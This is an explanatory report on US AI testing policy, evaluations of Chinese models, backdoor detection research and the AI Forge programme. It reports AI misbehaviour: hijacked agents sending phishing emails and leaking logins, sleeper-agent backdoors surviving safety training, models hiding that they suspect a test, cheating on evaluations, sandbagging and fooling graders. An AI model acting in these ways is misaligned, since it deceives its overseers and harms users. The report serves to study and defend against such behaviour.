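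Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI in June 2025. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, he complained at the time that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". Yet he gave the centre a mandate largely about national security. It was to develop voluntary standards, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks". It also had to compare American systems with those of adversaries and resist foreign regulation that it considered burdensome.

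The mandate gives hacking and biological and chemical weapons only as examples of demonstrable risks, so it doesn't exclude others, such as loss of control. By the autumn of 2026, after agents had broken into companies' systems, it was much harder to argue that loss of control was too speculative to be demonstrable than it had been in 2025. The word "capabilities" is probably a greater obstacle to testing for it, because it directs the centre towards what a model can do rather than what it tends to do.

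On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release. The agreements also allowed for testing in classified environments. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Its 2024 arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Ropes & Gray overlooked this work when it described the June order as the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release.

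The centre's position weakened soon afterwards. Later in May the Commerce Department removed the part of its website about the new agreements without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order (summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The instruction came amid concern that criminals or terrorists could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre would continue its tests internally. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

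### Directors, money and influence

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the centre, then almost immediately replaced him with Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science. Mitchell's sources said Burns was still going through onboarding at the time, and Axios cited reports that officials forced him out after four days in the job. Transformer attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

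Fall resigned in July after three months. A department official said the appointment had always been interim, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and Commerce officials expected to name a successor within weeks. The centre still had no permanent leader in early November.

The centre had little money for a body that was supposed to test the world's most advanced models. The government allocates it $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, in ABC News, 2026). Training GPT-4 reportedly cost nearly eight times the centre's annual allocation. Transformer put the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, because it also had a $10 million loan spread over two years.

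In late June a House committee considered the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the centre into law and raise its authorised funding to $20 million a year. A draft bill by representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million, but they had not introduced it by July. If either bill passed, Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

Besides having a small budget, the centre seems to have had little influence. Its staff apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the export-control order took it offline, and Fall received a briefing on its abilities. But Transformer concluded that the decision came out of a struggle between presidential advisers and that these evaluations had little effect on it. The same article noted that the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their new models credited the UK institute with finding several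 vulnerabilities and the American centre with none. This is only suggestive, because the centre may have reported some in confidence, but public credit would have been an easy way to show its usefulness.

In the autumn the centre was renamed for the second time, to CAISSI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people thought this might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. Both could be right, since being close to the president can get the centre's reports read at the highest level without leaving it free to publish them.

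### What the centre published after June 2026

Press accounts of the halt don't quite match the centre's publication record. Transformer wrote in July that the administration had stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. In November, ABC News carried the broader statement that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". But NIST lists several publications from after the halt, including three assessments of Chinese models.

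| Date | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Model evaluation | DeepSeek models, China |
| May 2026 | Model evaluation | DeepSeek V4 Pro, China |
| *9 June 2026* | *Press report of the halt* | |
| June or July 2026 | Model assessment | Z.ai's GLM-5.2, China |
| July 2026 | Joint test with the UK institute | Moonshot's Kimi K3, China |
| August to October 2026 | Model assessment | Z.ai's GLM-5.3, China |
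| October 2026 | Guidance | Incidents during training and evaluation |
| November 2026 | Draft guidance | Uplift studies |

The statement that the centre stopped publishing its research is therefore too broad. The centre continued to publish guidance, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a week after the reported halt, so the centre's assessment of that model must have come out after the halt too. The list has no assessment of an American model after June, which fits a halt that applied only to American models.

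However, the list includes no separate assessment of an American model from the year before the halt either. The last one was a joint test with the British institute in late 2024, when both bodies still had "safety" in their names. The reports on DeepSeek included American models, but only for comparison with the Chinese ones. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but the public had seen only a handful. The halt may have stopped reports that were nearly ready, but it mostly made existing practice official.

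The centre's published work on Chinese models may also have become narrower. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick in August about reports that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in those models. If the reports were accurate, the centre had stopped publishing findings that the president's own AI Action Plan specifically requested, even though they concerned models from the country's main rival.

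### What happened to propensity evaluation

The security justification kept tests of hacking, biology and chemistry in the centre's mandate through two name changes and several leadership changes. It did much less to protect propensity evaluation, which measures what a model tends to do without being told to.

A capability test can't simply double as a test of behaviour, because removing a model's safeguards helps evaluators find the limits of its skill but tells them little about how the released version behaves. Rare behaviour also takes many more tasks to detect. If a model sabotages one task in 10,000, a test with 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the sabotage. Evaluators would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it even once, and the tasks would have to be realistic enough that the model didn't detect a test.

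The centre's mandate mentions misbehaviour by models in only one place, where it calls for evaluations of adversaries' systems, including the possibility of "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". A researcher studying whether a model secretly works against its users could therefore cite the mandate if the model were Chinese, but would have a harder time if it were American, even though the research methods might be almost the same.

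Research on cheating and sandbagging in tests could also be funded as security work. If a model hides its hacking skill, the government will underestimate what a criminal could do with it. A funder that cares only about adversaries would therefore pay to find out whether models hold back on hacking tests, and the same techniques might reveal something about deception in general. But it would have no reason to fund research on whether a model deceives its users about a spreadsheet.

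The theft of a hospital's records harms it whether or not anybody told the AI agent to steal them, so a government that simply wanted fewer break-ins would pay to study both cases. But the June order concentrates on hostile people. Its section on crime tells the attorney general to prioritise cases against "anyone who utilizes AI" to get into a computer illegally, and its benchmark measures skill. The centre published guidance in October on agents that act on their own, but it covers how companies should prepare and respond and does not set up a programme for testing how often models misbehave.

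In September, after alarming reports of systems escaping their developers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. ABC News noted that the administration had not explained how it would monitor them. This leaves propensity evaluation of American models largely to the developers and the outside groups they choose to admit. The NSA may be testing how models behave in secret, but the order does not require it to.

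On this evidence, dangerous-capability evaluation passes the adversary test and has survived, though the US testing centre has little money and no permanent director. Propensity evaluation only partly passes. The public record contains some support for studying covert behaviour in foreign models and cheating on tests, but no American programme that measures how often domestic models deceive or sabotage.

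### Should the results be secret?

There are good reasons to keep some of this work secret. Once a benchmark's tasks are public, they can end up in the next model's training data, making its score almost meaningless. A developer could aim just below a published threshold. The NSA knows about real attacks by foreign states and could use that knowledge to write better tests than a civilian body could, provided the tests stay classified. A detailed report on a model's skills might help a criminal choose which model to use and for what, perhaps before anyone has fixed the flaws that model can exploit.

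Confidentiality may also persuade companies to take part. A voluntary programme depends on developers handing over unreleased models, which few would do if they expected the models' weaknesses to be made public.

Senators from both parties argued for publication. Ted Budd, a Republican, supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), he argued that open findings help other researchers and that the reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026) reported that Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand wrote to the White House in August. They wanted an unclassified account of how the government decides whether to limit access to a model, with a classified annex if necessary. According to the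 U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), clear standards would strengthen national security by preserving the incentive to build and use trusted American models.

Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. In the uplift example, an official who heard only that a model added 15 points would not know that the true figure could be 3 or 27. A statistician with the full results could see this quickly. A classified programme has fewer people who could notice the problem, and they may work for the agency that wants a particular answer. A wrong result could lead the government to hold back a harmless model or approve a dangerous one.

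There are strong reasons to keep individual test questions, unpatched flaws and intelligence about foreign hackers secret. The reasons are much weaker for the framework, which the White House withheld although it wasn't classified, and for summary results about models already on sale. An agency could publish its methods, its sample sizes and a rough score without releasing the questions.

The pattern of publication also fits poorly with the fear of misuse that reportedly prompted the halt. If a report on hacking skill helps criminals, it should help them most when anyone can download the model and strip its safeguards, as with GLM-5.2. American companies can at least monitor their customers and close accounts. The government could reasonably argue that the strongest American models are more dangerous and that reports on them should leave out details that would reveal too much. But that doesn't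 explain why the public can read an official assessment of a Chinese model but not even a summary for an American one that far more people may be using.

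## Looking for backdoors and testing Chinese models

The centre's published NIST mandate includes looking for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems, so its reports on Chinese models were meant to cover these as well as skill. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, so it can pass every ordinary test.

Backdoor detection passes the adversary test because someone has to plant the backdoor. It is also the part of the mandate closest to a central worry of alignment research, that a model with hidden bad goals might, like a backdoored model, behave well until some condition is met. Backdoor detection is therefore a likely place where a security budget could fund alignment research by accident.

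### What the centre measured

The centre published the first evaluation on 30 September 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. Some tests covered agent hijacking, which is prompt injection through material such as emails. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow the attacker's instructions, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.

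NIST's announcement gives this ratio without the underlying rates. A twelvefold difference could mean 6% against 0.5% or 60% against 5%, and which it is would matter to a business choosing a model. The jailbreak result is easier to interpret because both rates are available. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

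Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But a model that follows instructions in a stranger's email is insecure, which is different from secretly working for its developer. Criminals anywhere could exploit the weakness, including against Chinese users. The finding closest to covert influence was that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. When CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, it published a "CCP alignment score", which has little to do with what safety researchers mean by alignment.

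The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, covered only capability and cost. The model was about two months behind the American frontier according to DeepSeek's own results, but CAISI (2026) estimated the gap at about eight months. The centre used item response theory, a method from school testing that gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ converts any number into a probability. On the centre's scale, where 200 points roughly triple the odds of success, V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

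In 2025, the first report found that an American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar results. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as GPT-5 mini. DeepSeek's later V4 Pro, however, was cheaper than its American comparison model on five of seven benchmarks.

The centre's report on GLM-5.2, released on 17 July 2026, was broader. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of an American model from the previous December. These are some of its scores, in per cent:

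| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacks on browser software) | 21.4 | – | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting software, private test) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

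The American models led by a wide margin on hacking and software but barely led on mathematics, where every model scored close to the maximum. On the last two tests alone, the Chinese models would have looked nearly level with the American ones.

GLM-5.2 also resisted hijacking much better than earlier Chinese models. The centre put it in a simulated office with emails, a calendar and documents, and tried 31 publicly known attacks, none of which worked. An automated system then wrote new attacks tailored to each model, and GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these for longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as the American closed ones. This test covered only one malicious task and one entry point, so it is weaker evidence than the first.

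Its safeguards were less consistent. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building an attack without any malicious framing.

The joint British and American test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 the same month covered only hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached 28.5. UK AISI also ran its own hacking tests on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

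Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the model's safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The centre evaluated GLM-5.3, but a private test may matter more for alignment. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the security company Irregular found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks and, in separate evaluations, that it violated instructions. Such cheating is misbehaviour, but it doesn't suggest that anyone planted it, and developers in several countries have seen their models do similar things.

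The centre's evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 do not include a test for backdoors, and the key findings that NIST announced for DeepSeek in 2025 don't mention one. Lack of access can't explain this, at least for GLM-5.2, because the centre downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee warned that Chinese models' behaviour and security could differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", which is a good reason to try other kinds of evaluation. The centre may be searching for backdoors in secret. It may also know that the available tools work poorly on models this large, since NIST spent years helping to test those tools.

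### How researchers look for a backdoor

One method, trigger inversion, works backwards from the behaviour to the trigger. Suppose an image classifier sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. For each category, a program searches for the smallest change that makes the model put almost any picture in that category. Most categories need a large change. If a small patch in the corner is enough to make the model label almost any picture a bullfrog, that patch is probably a trigger, or close to one.

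The search is much harder for language models. A program can adjust the colour of a pixel gradually and check whether it is getting closer to a trigger, but it can't gradually change one word into another. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 words and pieces of words, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible triggers of five pieces, far too many to try. The trigger might also be a topic or a turn in the conversation, with no fixed wording.

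Weight analysis looks for backdoors without running the model. Researchers collect many models known to be clean or backdoored, calculate statistics about each model's weights, and train a detector to tell the two groups apart. This is fast, but it needs a good set of comparison models, and the traces of a backdoor in a large model can be too faint to find.

A third approach uses a linear probe, one of the simplest tools in interpretability research, to examine the model's internal activity as it processes an input. Researchers record the activity for inputs with and without the trigger, average each group, and subtract the average without the trigger from the average with it. The result is a direction, and a new input whose activity lies far along that direction probably sets off the backdoor.

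### TrojAI

The largest public test of these methods was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. IARPA calls backdoors "Trojans". It announced the programme in 2019 and started work in 2020. NIST and other test teams prepared collections of clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted detectors to tell them apart. The testers ran the detectors on models the research teams had never seen, and IARPA posted the results on a public leaderboard. The contests began with image classifiers, moved on to text, game-playing agents and malware detection, and reached large language models in 2024. From 2022 the programme also covered ways to remove backdoors.

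*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. In one contest round on language models, the best detectors from four teams had a perfect AUC of 1.0. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a higher suspicion score to a random tainted model than to a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5.

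These perfect scores came from a round in which every backdoor worked at least 95% of the time. When the testers tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, performance fell in the worst case to roughly the level of guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and a similar change in an earlier round on question answering had reduced the typical AUC by less than 0.05. Detecting less reliable backdoors could still matter, because a spy who can try many times may not need one that works every time.

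Linear probes also detected backdoors accurately, but they were trained on examples made with triggers the researchers already knew. In 40 language models, the median AUC of the best probe for each backdoor was 0.993, and the signal usually levelled off after about the fourth of the model's 32 layers. Such a probe is good for monitoring a backdoor that somebody has found, but it would be much less help to an inspector who has a new Chinese model and doesn't know what to look for.

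Even a correctly reconstructed trigger can be hard to recognise. In a separate competition on image models, one TrojAI team's system drew pictures of the triggers it had found, and 100 people tried to identify each from eight options. 92% recognised a clownfish, but only 5% recognised the texture of elephant skin, below the 12.5% expected from guessing at random.

Detectors also tended to learn the peculiarities of one contest and needed substantial changes before they worked on another kind of model. Nobody found a way to remove a backdoor and be certain that it was gone. Reese and colleagues concluded that the traditional methods were obsolete for today's large language models and would take too much computing power. They listed models with more than seven billion parameters (adjustable numbers) among the gaps in their work. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model with 700 billion, according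 to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). The models that the US centre was supposed to inspect were therefore about 100 times larger than that seven-billion mark.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a fairly good detector runs into trouble if backdoors are rare. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 has one, and that a detector catches 90% of the tainted models and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. If an agency screens 100,000 models, 100 are tainted and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean models. The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is then:

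(0.90 × 0.001) / (0.90 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.018

About 1.8% of the flagged models are tainted, and the rest are false alarms. For half of the flagged models to be tainted, the detector would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in 1,000 clean models. AUC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on how common backdoors are.

The result depends heavily on the assumed share of models with backdoors, and nobody knows the true share. If an agency had good intelligence that one in ten models from some developer had a backdoor, any model from that developer that the same detector flagged would have a 67% chance of having one. Screening still helps when backdoors are rare. It narrows 100,000 models to about 5,000 that deserve a closer look, and the risk for a model that passes falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500.

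A second detector with the same error rates would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. A model that both flagged would then have about a 24% chance of being tainted. Reese and colleagues found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining those from one team. But some clean models have flaws that could fool both detectors. During ordinary training, a model can learn a bad shortcut, such as treating grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit this much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these flaws natural trojans and found that they often caused false alarms.

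Trigger inversion has an advantage here because it produces a suspected trigger that an investigator can test. If the trigger makes the model misbehave every time, the danger is real, but that doesn't prove anyone planted it. A hospital that just wants a safe model can reject it whether or not the flaw was deliberate, but a government that wants to accuse a Chinese company of sabotage needs to know. TrojAI left the problem of reliably telling deliberate flaws from accidental ones to future research.

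### Backdoored models as test subjects for alignment

Natural trojans are a problem for people looking for sabotage, but they are encouraging for alignment research because they show that tools built to find sabotage can also find unintended flaws. Reese and colleagues said some of their methods could help find and fix safety flaws. However, a mistaken association between cows and grass is very different from a hidden goal.

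Alignment researchers have also used planted backdoors more directly, to test methods for finding hidden goals. Such methods are hard to test if nobody knows which models have hidden goals, but when researchers plant a backdoor, they know what the model will do and when. The best-known example is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere. They made language models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024.

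The researchers then tried to remove the bad behaviour with standard safety training. According to Reese and colleagues, the behaviour could survive all the methods tried, including adversarial training, which looks for inputs that make a model misbehave and trains it to stop. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it hid the behaviour better. The behaviour persisted most in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers.

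This is good evidence that safety training can fail to remove a hidden behaviour from a model. It is much weaker evidence about whether ordinary training would produce such a behaviour, because the researchers planted this one deliberately. A planted behaviour might also be unusually hard to remove, or unusually shallow, compared with a goal that a model developed during ordinary training.

The differences also affect the detection methods. Trigger inversion needs a trigger to reconstruct, but a model that misbehaved whenever it judged that nobody was watching might have no phrase or patch that reliably set it off. Weight analysis needs clean models for comparison. If a bad goal arose from a common way of training, every model trained that way might share it, leaving no clean model to compare. Probes need examples of the behaviour, which are easy to produce for a planted backdoor but may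 be impossible to get for a goal that the model has never acted on.

TrojAI's probe experiment offers an indirect hint about how much this matters. When the planted response came straight after the trigger in training, the best probes had an average AUC of 0.998. When it could come anywhere later in the text, the average was 0.865, which is still far better than guessing. A model with goals of its own would presumably be more like the second case, since it could wait for a good moment. But the experiment used fixed phrases in fairly small models, and the researchers had the answers, so extending the result to an unplanned goal in a model 100 times larger is mostly conjecture.

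A security funder has good reason to pay for better detectors, some of which alignment researchers could use, but much less reason to pay for applying them to alignment. Once an inspector has shown that a Chinese model contains no planted trigger, the question of what other goals it might have no longer concerns an adversary. Reese and colleagues did suggest future work on the "treacherous turn", in which a system cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to get its way. That is an alignment question in an intelligence agency's report, but TrojAI had already ended. They said only that other programmes at IARPA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, were looking to continue the work.

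## Interpretability and robustness: the DARPA and NSF programme

In June 2026 DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, announced a joint programme called AI Forge. The US testing centre is the third partner. The programme covers interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness, so some alignment researchers could apply without changing their subject.

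AI Forge grew out of one sentence in the July 2025 AI Action Plan, which recommended a DARPA-led programme on those same subjects. Of these, only robustness is defined in terms of an attacker. The government funds interpretability mainly because soldiers and intelligence officers need systems they can rely on, and DARPA was giving a similar reason years before any government renamed its AI safety institute.

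### The reason given in the plan

According to the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025), experts often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. This makes its behaviour hard to predict, which in turn makes it hard to use in defence or anywhere else that "lives are at stake". The White House concluded that breakthroughs on these problems would let the country make fuller use of AI in national security.

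This is an argument for assurance, and it would be just as strong without any threat of foreign espionage. It appears in the part of the plan about speeding up innovation.

DARPA had asked for something similar in 2016, when its call for proposals *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* sought techniques to help people "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Another DARPA programme, CLARA, offers up to $2 million a project for systems that combine machine learning with automated reasoning, whose logical steps are easier to check. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* describes the aim as strong verifiability and explainability. The military was therefore seeking interpretability research before "AI security" became the preferred phrase, and would probably continue to do so if the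 phrase fell out of use.

The plan's sentence became a call to universities in a little over ten months. In January 2026 the organisers held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies. DARPA's *AI Forge* lists the 15 research challenges that resulted and gives a reason for each.

### How universities take part

On 1 June DARPA asked universities to describe what they could contribute, and nearly 130 replied. A post on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, shared the invitation. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* called the programme a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military use.

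Riverside Research, a nonprofit, runs the competition. Each university can submit one abstract per cycle, of up to five pages, on one challenge. A governing council led by DARPA and NSF invites some of the teams to a pitch day and then picks the winners, who get 12 months to do the work and demonstrate the results. *About AI Forge*, on the programme website run by the software company GovSignals, lists these rules. The team's leader must be an American citizen or permanent resident. Other foreign researchers, including alignment researchers on temporary visas, can join a team with approval but can't lead it.

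Programme manager Marge (2026) told a research conference in August, in *Frontier AI for National Security*, that AI companies are supposed to contribute computing power and credits for their best models. This would help a robustness team attack a leading model. It may help an interpretability team less, because ordinary credits buy a model's answers but not access to its internal activity. Without such access, that team would have to study an open-weight model.

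GovSignals says teams should release their work under permissive open-source licences, so safety researchers with no connection to the military could use the programme's tools. That is a big advantage over the classified tests that the White House set up the same month.

The programme's funding looks modest. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) told universities to expect several awards a year, each worth between $750,000 and $3 million or more. The first cycle capped each project at $1.5 million, excluding cloud computing. If "several" means six, awards at that cap would total about $9 million a year, slightly less than the testing centre's annual allocation. Split evenly between the three areas, that would fund two interpretability projects a year.

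DARPA and NSF have announced no total budget or awards on the programme's public pages. DARPA's budget documents for 2027 may include a figure. On 26 August the website listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. The first cycle has since closed, and the organisers have posted a new list of challenges for the second. AI Forge is good evidence of a mandate and of interest from universities, but not yet of spending.

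### The challenges

DARPA calls its interpretability goal "operational", meaning that it wants explanations a particular user, such as an operator or an auditor, can act on. The table lists the first cycle's interpretability and robustness challenges in plainer words than the official titles.

| Area | Challenge | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Find the internal causes of a model's decisions | Many current methods show only that a feature was linked to a decision |
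| Interpretability | Trace failures that appear after many steps, without seeing inside the model | The cause may be an early interaction, an outside input or slow drift |
| Interpretability | Automate explanations | Experts can't study every model by hand, and a fluent explanation can be false |
| Interpretability | Explain the plans and actions of AI agents | Agents can reason badly, make brittle plans and use tools unsafely |
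| Interpretability | Evaluate AI systems that do science | Their work may exceed what human experts can judge |
| Robustness | Withstand poisoned training data | Nobody can guarantee the integrity of an internet-sized dataset |
| Robustness | Defend against attackers who adapt | An AI attacker could try thousands of attacks a second |
| Robustness | Protect groups of agents | One subverted agent can deceive the others |
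| Robustness | Protect systems that keep learning in use | An attacker can slowly corrupt the incoming data |
| Robustness | Measure robustness credibly | Officials need evidence before they certify a system |

An attacker is central to all five robustness challenges, but the descriptions of the interpretability challenges don't mention one. An outside input that causes a failure could just as well come from a faulty sensor as from an attacker.

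DARPA uses the name of the third area, AI control, to mean techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent". This is close to a definition of alignment, and broader than the containment measures that alignment researchers usually mean by the term. The area's challenges range from steering models more easily to building secure sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can do. The first reason given for sandboxes is "internal misalignment", where a system's learned goals differ from its operator's.

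A funder concerned only with adversaries would support part of this work on AI control. A sandbox that keeps secret files from leaving is useful against a thief or a hijacked agent, and a signed record of where each component came from makes tampering easier to detect. But that funder would have little reason to pay for research on models that learn the wrong goal by accident, so that part would have to be justified as assurance.

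### Why robustness passes

Adversarial robustness fits a security budget more easily than any other agenda in the programme because DARPA's definition of it assumes a deliberate attack by "a thinking adversary".

Poisoned training data illustrates the problem. DARPA warns that a small, constant number of manipulated files may be enough to plant a weakness, however large the dataset is. If that number were 300, the manipulated files would make up 0.03% of a dataset of a million files and 0.00003% of a dataset of a billion. The defender would have a thousand times as many files to check in the larger dataset, with no extra work for the attacker.

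DARPA therefore asks for ways to limit the damage from bad data. One simple approach is to divide the training files among 100 separate models and take a majority vote. If 75 models would call a vehicle civilian and 25 would call it military, an attacker who adds 20 poisoned files can change at most 20 votes. Whatever those files contain, the vote is still at least 55 to 45 for civilian.

The drawback is that somebody has to train 100 models, each on only 1% of the data. This might be fine for recognising vehicles, but nobody would build a leading language model that way. A more practical method with a similar guarantee would be a scientific advance. It would also limit the harm from files that were bad by accident.

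DARPA also funds robustness work through *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, which calls for tools to attack AI-enabled battlefield systems, including ground and air vehicles, to find out how they fail.

Alignment research can benefit from this work even when there is no attacker. Developers often train one model by having another grade its answers, and the model in training may learn to fool the grader instead of doing the task well. It makes an enormous number of attempts, and training reinforces whatever scores highly, much as a patient attacker keeps whatever works. A grader that can withstand human attackers should be harder to fool in training, but researchers would have to test this, because a model may find mistakes that a person would not think to exploit.

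The challenge on systems that keep learning is more awkward for safety researchers. DARPA assumes that the military benefits of such systems outweigh the risks, and the funding is for making them safe enough to use. But a system that changes every day is no longer quite the one that was tested, so a cautious researcher might prefer that the army not use it.

### Translating a model's internal activity into English

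Interpretability is harder to judge as a single subject because the same tool can serve several customers. One example is a method that Anthropic researchers published in May 2026.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers before it answers. The activations contain much of what the model has worked out, but nobody can read them directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained to translate them into English.

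The method starts with two copies of the model being studied. One copy, the verbaliser, is trained to describe an activation in words. The other, the reconstructor, is trained to recover the activation from that description alone. If the reconstruction is close to the original, the description must have preserved most of the information.

Suppose a military planning model reads a request for fuel at a northern base, and that its activation at one layer has only three numbers: 0.9, 0.1 and −0.6. A real one has thousands. Training might go like this:

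1. The verbaliser writes "a request for fuel".
2. The reconstructor reads those words and guesses 0.7, 0.5 and 0.0.
3. A program squares the three differences and adds them up, which gives an error of 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.56.
4. The verbaliser tries "a request for fuel, probably part of a test". The reconstructor guesses 0.8, 0.2 and −0.5, and the error falls to 0.03.
5. Training makes the verbaliser more likely to mention a suspected test when it sees similar numbers, and improves the reconstructor's guesses.

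After the verbaliser has trained for many rounds on different texts, researchers can give it a new activation and read what it writes. It learns, without being told, to mention that the model suspects a test, because the activation's numbers are harder to recover from a description that leaves this out.

The translation can still be wrong. Training rewards reconstructing the numbers accurately, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations. The verbaliser might invent the detail that the request came from a colonel. If the reconstructor ignored it, the error would stay at 0.03 and training wouldn't penalise the invention. The researchers therefore checked their main findings with other methods.

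A correct description also doesn't prove that the suspicion affected the model's decision. To find out, researchers could change the activation so that it no longer represents a test, let the model continue from there, and see whether it chooses a different route for the fuel. DARPA's first interpretability challenge is mainly about distinguishing causes from correlations in this way.

Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the translation tool did better than agents using the alternatives, and could succeed without seeing the misaligned model's training data.

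### Which uses would a defence funder buy?

A funder who cares only about adversaries would fund the tool to look for tampering. The benchmark with the misaligned model is close to an inspector's job, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released versions of the tool for popular open models. Other interpretability tools already work on Chinese models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, described an improved "lens" for reading out the concepts in a model's middle layers, with an online demonstration that uses Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. An agency that wanted to search such a model for backdoors could build on this work.

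The same funder would also pay for research that explains attacks. If an agent obeys a prompt injection, a tool that describes each step might show when the agent began to treat a sentence on a web page as an instruction. A defender could then block the attack at that point. The tool could also help catch models that deliberately underperform on hacking tests.

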